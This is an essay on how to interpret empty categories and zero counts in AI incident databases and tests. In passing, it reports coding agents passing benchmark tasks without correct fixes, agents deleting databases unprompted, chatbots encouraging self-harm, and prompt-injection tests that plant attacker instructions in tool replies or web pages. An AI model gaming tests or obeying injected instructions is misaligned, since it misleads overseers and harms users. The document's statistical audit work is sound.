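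OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. The audit was a reasonable way to find out why progress had stalled, but because it covered only failures, it could not show how many passes were false. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which agents passed 5.2% of the tasks in the same benchmark without a correct fix.

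Wang, Alam and colleagues checked both the models and the simulations for faults when they rebuilt reported agent failures in simulation. In 51 of their 108 replications, none of the five main models caused the reported harm. In 23 of these, older or weaker models caused it with the simulation unchanged, so those simulations worked and the main models had avoided the mistake. Another 16 produced the harm only after repairs to the simulation, such as giving the agent more turns or restoring a detail of the original product, and the remaining 12 never produced it.

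The researchers also found faults in replications that had succeeded. Seven lacked a sound control, which is a version that differs only in lacking the suspected cause. In two others, a malicious mail server copied every message, so any email the agent sent counted as harm. Four contained a sentence about scoring or a deadline that was not in the original reports, but all four still produced the harm when it was removed. The overall 89% success rate includes these replications, and readers would not have known about the problems if the team had examined only its failures.

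Automated reviewers can help with such audits, though they raise many false alarms. In a separate test on 26 simulations, a reviewing model and scripted checks rejected all eight faulty ones, but they also rejected 11 of the 18 sound ones. Eight faulty simulations are too few to show that such checks rarely miss a fault. Another AI agent labeled which simulations were faulty, and it may have missed some of the same faults as the reviewer. A person should therefore treat a rejection as a reason to run the four tests, and should also run them on some of the accepted simulations.

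## What a count of zero means

Coding usually leaves some zero-count cells, which are categories, or combinations of categories, to which the coders assigned no report. Readers can easily take an empty cell as evidence that such events don't happen. Jiao and colleagues publish a list of theirs. In the 1,331 incidents involving children that they coded, 14 types of harm to an individual child and 24 types of harm to wider society had no cases.

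Impersonation, one of the 14, has a count of zero. Yet the study's examples include a chatbot persona that imitated a recently deceased teenager, which is listed under harms to representation, dignity and social identity. The zero therefore does not mean that the study's data contain no cases of AI systems impersonating children.

A category can be empty for five reasons, and more than one may apply.

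| Why the category is empty | How to check |
|---|---|
| The definitions make a case impossible, or nearly so | Try to write a report that belongs there under the codebook |
| The inclusion rules keep such events out | Read the list of exclusions, and count the category again before any filtering |
| Such events happen but do not reach the collection | Look in sources that do not depend on the news, such as surveys, company data or mandatory filings |
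| Coders miss the cases or file them elsewhere | Reread the neighbouring categories, and plant known cases among the reports |
| Such events are rare or absent | Rule out the other explanations, then calculate the largest share that the zero allows |

### Impossible by definition or left out by rule

The child study uses some of the same codes for individual children and for society. "Damage to public health" has no cases at the individual level and "self-harm" has none at the level of society, but both have many at the other level, where they make more sense. One child's illness is not damage to public health, so that zero comes from the layout of the codebook and isn't evidence about harm to children.

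DISC has a similar problem. Allmendinger and colleagues found 22 of their 24 risk types among the 1,901 incidents they matched to companies' securities filings. One of the 24 is "AI welfare and rights", which covers concern for the treatment of AI systems. But the codebook counts only living entities, never AI systems, as subjects of harm, so an event that harmed only an AI system would have no victim and would probably not count as an incident. If nobody can write a short imaginary report that belongs in a category, the team should redefine the category or drop it.

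Inclusion rules are easier to check because teams usually publish them. Besides deepfakes, *The Agent Incident Registry* excludes audits of biased output, disputes over training data, and non-generative systems that decide who is eligible for something. It acknowledges that it therefore cannot support general claims about automated discrimination. A table based on the registry should mark these categories "excluded" instead of giving them a zero.

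A team's later filters can also remove every incident from a category, and readers may not notice the filters. DISC's matched set includes only incidents involving a company with securities filings both before and after the incident. This requirement cut the share of malicious actors and misuse from 43% of all incidents to 8% of matched ones, because sources often don't name a company in such cases. A risk type missing from the 1,901 matched incidents could still occur among the other 7,100, which readers can check because the data are public.

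Test suites also exclude some kinds of failure. InjecAgent is a set of 1,054 tests for AI agents, each of which places an attacker's instruction in a tool's reply. It doesn't test for failures that happen without an attacker, although the registry contains 92 of them. An agent could therefore pass every test and still delete someone's database without being told to.

### Events that never reach the collection

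Mengesha and colleagues list six filters between a harmful event and a database entry. The harm has to be detectable, and somebody has to recognise that AI played a part in it. Somebody then has to make a record that survives, and the record has to reach a person who reports it. Finally, the report has to reach the database and fall within its scope.

If each filter let through half of the events, only one in 64 would reach the database, and a category with 100 real events would still show zero about one time in five. Slow, diffuse harms would probably be missed even more often. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model.

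Their study of chatbots and self-harm shows how large the gap can be. They found two matching incidents in the AIID for 2024, both suicides, and would have found none if the news had not covered those deaths. They then combined OpenAI's figures on how often users show signs of suicidal planning, and on how its models respond, with estimates of how many Americans use chatbots. This gave about 2.4 million conversations that year in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. The estimate is rough because it assumes that people use other chatbots as they use ChatGPT and that those chatbots respond similarly. But even if it were a hundred times too high, the database would have captured almost none of these conversations.

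Collections of other corporate incidents have the same gap. In *No Data Is Not No Risk*, Iwata, Laurmaa and Hisano (2026) studied a database of business misconduct in which about 67% of entities had no recorded incident since 2007. Coverage varied with a company's size, country and sector. In 2024, 7.7% of the 297,642 entities had a recorded incident, but a broader dataset suggested that at least 12% carried the underlying risk.

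Iwata and colleagues therefore treated the companies without records as unlabelled instead of clean. Their model used ownership links between companies and could usefully rank those with no earlier record by how likely they were to have an incident in 2025. The 12% is an assumption based on proprietary data, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The approach still seems right for AI developers, because a small company may have no recorded incidents only because the press didn't cover it.

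### Cases that coders miss or file elsewhere

The child study has no cases of "anxiety / distress" and 36 of "emotional distress". Its description of emotional distress includes anxiety, so the two codes overlap, and the coders seem to have used only one. Rereading those 36 incidents would quickly show how many belong under "anxiety / distress".

The study's coders could also assign only one individual-level harm to each incident. A zero therefore means that they never chose that harm as the main one, though it may have occurred many times. They put 316 incidents under sexualisation and none under "dehumanization / objectification", but many people would say that a fake nude image of a classmate objectifies her.

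To measure how often coders would recognise a case that belongs in an empty category, the team can take 20 reports that fit the category from another database, mix them into the coders' normal work and count how many the coders label correctly. If the coders miss most of them, the team should rewrite the definition and recode before it publishes a zero. Rereading neighbouring categories can find misfiled cases, but it doesn't measure this rate. Agreement statistics can't measure it either, because no coder used the category.

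### The rule of three

If these checks find nothing, the category may really be rare. The next step is to calculate how common it could be without producing a single case. Suppose a share t of reports belongs in the category. The chance that n independent reports contain none is (1 − t) multiplied by itself n times. The 95% upper bound is the value of t at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − t)ⁿ = 0.05

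t = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When t is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − t is close to −t, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The bound is therefore about 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. It is about 0.23% for 1,331 reports and about 10% for a subgroup of 30, or 9.5% by the exact formula.

Here n should include only the reports that a coder could have given the label. For harm to the individual child, that leaves 1,219 of the child study's incidents, so the bound for impersonation as the main harm is 0.25%. If the 112 uncoded incidents had all involved impersonation, its share would have been 8.4%. That is very unlikely, but it shows that missing information can matter far more than sampling error. Every entry in the registry's field on agents' tools is "unknown", so n is zero and an empty value is compatible with any share.

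The bound also assumes that coders recognise every case. If they catch only 60% (their sensitivity), the chance that a report produces a label is 0.6 × t, and the bound becomes:

3 / (0.6 × 1,331) = 0.38%

The 60% is itself uncertain. If the coders caught six of ten planted cases, the true figure could be as low as 31%, which would raise the bound to about 0.7%.

The same calculation works for tests of AI models. Wang and colleagues report that if a model causes no harm in 30 simulated sessions, its true harm rate could still be about 11%. This is higher than the one-sided bound of 9.5% because they use the upper end of a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% above it instead of 5%. Their figure applies only to the models and simulation they tested, because older models or a repaired simulation often produced harm that the main models had not produced.

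### Why the bound is not a rate in the world

The rule of three gives an upper bound on a category's share of reports collected in the same way, not on how often such events happen. If journalists never cover a certain kind of harm, a team could collect 10,000 news reports, find no cases, and get a bound of 0.03% even if the harm happened every day.

To estimate how many events occurred from the number of reports, an analyst needs to know the chance that an event reaches the database. In the example with six filters, that chance was one in 64, so a count of zero would be compatible with up to about 190 events. Nobody knows the real chance for most AI harms.

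The rule also fails when reports cluster, because ten reports about one product carry less information than ten unrelated reports. This is a concern for the child study, which took 1,143 of its 1,331 incidents from the OECD monitor. The monitor processes news in a rolling four-day window, so later coverage of an event can become a new entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for cases of chatbots and self-harm in the United States and found 85 matching entries from 2024 and 2025. Four individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about general trends.

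Jiao and colleagues excluded duplicates, but they warn that databases may record related events separately and that one platform can generate many incidents. If their collection were equivalent to only 300 independent reports, the upper bound would be 1%.

The registry's interval for realised harm allows a rough estimate of this effect. For the 336 records in which a generative system acted, resampling by website widens it from 9 to 23 percentage points. The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the records are worth about:

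336 × (9/23)² = 51 independent records

The rule of three then gives about 6%, compared with 0.9% for 336 records. The correction would differ for another category, because some websites specialise in one kind of weakness. But it is probably more accurate than assuming every record is independent.

### How a prior changes the answer

A Bayesian analyst combines the reports with an earlier belief, called a prior. A convenient way to express the prior is as imaginary earlier reports, with a cases and b non-cases (a beta distribution). If n new reports contain no cases, the average estimate is:

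a / (a + b + n)

The table shows the results for three priors.

| Prior | Estimate after 0 of 30 | 95% upper limit | Estimate after 0 of 1,331 | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every share is equally likely (a = 1, b = 1) | 3.1% | 9.2% | 0.08% | 0.22% |
| Five cases in 100 earlier reports (a = 5, b = 95) | 3.8% | 7.0% | 0.35% | 0.64% |
| One case in 1,000 earlier reports (a = 1, b = 999) | 0.10% | 0.29% | 0.04% | 0.13% |

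With a count of zero in 30 reports, the upper limit on the true share can be anything from 0.3% to 9%, depending only on the prior. Even with 1,331 reports, the highest limit is about five times the lowest. A prior that treats every share as equally likely gives almost the same limits as the rule of three.

The second prior also reveals a possible problem with the data. If 5% of reports belonged in the category, 1,331 reports should contain about 67 cases, and finding none would be almost impossible. The calculation still produces an estimate of 0.35%, between the prior's 5% and the observed zero. I would not publish that estimate without finding out whether the earlier reports came from a different kind of source, or whether an inclusion rule had removed the cases.

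A prior is most useful when a team has earlier data collected and coded in the same way as the current data. Otherwise the rule of three is easier to defend, because readers don't have to accept anyone's prior beliefs.

### Categories that nobody has used yet

The rule of three works for a category that an analyst chose before seeing the counts. A team may also want to know what share of future incidents will fall outside all the categories it has used so far. The Good-Turing estimate of that share is the fraction of recorded incidents that are the only one in their category.

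If any one incident in the collection had arrived last, it would have looked new only if no other incident shared its category. The share of incidents that are alone in their category is therefore a reasonable estimate of the chance that the next incident will look new.

Wang and colleagues sorted 199 agent incidents by ten settings, such as coding or payments, and nine root causes. Each pair of a setting and a root cause is a class, so 90 classes were possible. They found incidents in 38 of these, and their table of counts has 14 classes with exactly one incident. The estimate is:

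14 / 199 = 7.0%

So about one in 14 further incidents would fall into a class that is now empty. The rule of three is not valid for the 52 empty classes as a group, because the analyst would have chosen those classes for being empty. Applying it anyway would give an upper bound of only 1.5%.

The estimate is not very precise. Its standard error depends on the number of classes with one incident (f₁ = 14) and with two (f₂ = 6):

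SE = √((f₁/n × (1 − f₁/n) + 2 × f₂/n) / n) = 0.025

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 2% to 12%. It also holds only if future incidents resemble past ones, which is doubtful. Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, and new uses of agents could bring new kinds of failure.

Coding errors can push the estimate up, since a mislabelled incident may land in a class that would otherwise be empty. This is a real risk here because the language model that recoded some of these incidents blind often assigned a different root cause. The 14 incidents that are the only ones in their class are worth rereading before the estimate is used. If four of them belonged in classes that already had incidents, and no other labels changed, the estimate would fall to 5%.

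Good-Turing doesn't predict which class will appear next. It also can't detect an eleventh setting or a tenth root cause if coders must assign every incident to an existing category, which is another reason to include a "none fits" code.

### Zeros in cross-tables

Splitting incidents by two fields produces many zeros, most of which mean very little. If setting and root cause were unrelated, the expected count in a cell would be its row total multiplied by its column total, divided by 199. That figure is below one for 35 of the 52 empty cells in Wang and colleagues' table. For example, five incidents involved customer-facing agents and two came from an agent's attempt to recover from an error, so the expected overlap is 0.05 incidents and a count of zero is unsurprising.

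Only four of the empty cells have an expected count above three, which is roughly where the probability of a zero falls below 5%. The clearest case combines vendors' own evaluations with untrusted instructions, such as a malicious web page that redirects an agent. Its expected count is 12.4, so chance can't plausibly explain the zero. But the cell may be empty because researchers mostly demonstrate such attacks on products already on sale, and coders would then enter the product's setting. The zero is therefore poor evidence that agents resist malicious instructions in vendors' tests.

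Readers also need the total for each cell. The table below uses registry records in which a generative system acted, and it covers weaknesses that researchers disclosed responsibly.

| Autonomy of the system | Records | Realised harm | 95% upper bound if zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 57 | 1 | – |
| Needs approval for consequential actions | 13 | 0 | 21% |
| Semi-autonomous | 74 | 0 | 4% |
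| Fully autonomous | 20 | 1 | – |

Both zeros would look the same in a table without totals. The zero for systems that need approval is much weaker evidence, and it does not show that approval prevented harm. The registry has only one record of an attack seen in the wild for such systems, and it involved realised harm.

A cell can also be empty because the question is too narrow. Mengesha and colleagues describe a search for cases in which a language model helped a teenager die by suicide. Such a search would find few full matches but many partial ones, such as those in which an adult died or a teenager survived. They suggest broadening a question when partial matches greatly outnumber full ones. If a team keeps the narrow question, it should publish the number of partial matches next to the zero.

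### Merging sparse categories

Merging works well when two codes mean nearly the same thing. The child study could combine "anxiety / distress" with "emotional distress" while losing almost no information. Its seven empty environmental codes, such as air pollution and noise pollution, could also become a single code for environmental harm, which has two incidents.

Merging codes with different meanings can change a study's conclusions. Allmendinger and colleagues found that for 98% of incidents that harmed social systems, such as the information ecosystem, companies' filings never disclosed the relevant risk type. When they merged the 24 risk types into seven domains, the figure fell to 58%. A company that had warned about inaccurate chatbot answers now also counted as having disclosed harm to the information ecosystem. The figure for system failures stayed at 33%, so checking only that result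 would not have revealed the problem.

The team should therefore decide which labels to merge by comparing their definitions, preferably during the pilot, and should keep the original codes in the data. If a small collection had no cases of "misuse with system failure" and the team merged that label into "misuse" to make the table tidier, readers could no longer see that the coders had looked for misuse cases with a fault to repair and found none.

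### When to give no estimate

Mengesha and colleagues list four common problems with incident counts, one of which is treating sparse or missing data as an absence of harm. Part of their solution is to sort evidence into four tiers. The last column of the table shows how the tiers apply to an empty category.

| Tier | Evidence | What a team can report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash filings | The zero, with the filing rules and an upper bound |
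| 2 | Several partial sources that together support an estimate | The estimate from those sources |
| 3 | Experts who can agree on a plausible range | The range, and how the team chose the experts |
| 4 | None of these | No estimate |

In the second tier, an incident database normally provides a minimum, because the true number of harms can't be lower than the number on record. For an empty category, that minimum is zero, so the estimate depends entirely on the other sources.

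Mengesha and colleagues give no estimate when experts cannot agree or when the top of the plausible range is more than 100 times the bottom. If experts thought that between 20 and 1,000 events happened each year, a team could publish the range. If they thought it was between 20 and 5,000, the team should say it doesn't know. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, but setting it in advance makes it harder to publish a convenient guess.

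Abstaining will probably be common for deliberate harms. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends in AI cyberattacks or deepfake scams, partly because attackers do not announce themselves and failed attacks go unreported. They regard being unable to classify a trend as a finding, because it shows where better data are needed.

### Wording for a zero

A table should distinguish "0 of 1,219" from "excluded", "not assessed" and "no estimate". The note below shows how a team could report the empty code for impersonation, with brackets marking the results the team would need to add.

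> We coded 1,219 incidents for harm to an individual child and assigned none to "impersonation". We gave each incident only one such code, so some incidents coded as another harm may also have involved impersonation. We reread [number] incidents in neighbouring categories and found [number] that could also fit "impersonation". Our coders recognised [number] of [number] planted impersonation cases. If the reports are independent, impersonation is the main harm in at most [0.25% divided by the share of planted cases recognised] of reports collected this way (95% upper bound). We do not know how many such events go unreported, so we cannot estimate how often AI systems impersonate children.

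If the team rereads the reports and finds cases whose main harm was impersonation, it should correct the labels and publish the new count. For an excluded category, a shorter note is enough: "We did not collect deepfakes, so this table cannot show how common they are." A press release may have room for only one sentence, such as "We found no cases in 1,219 reports, but our sources could have missed many."
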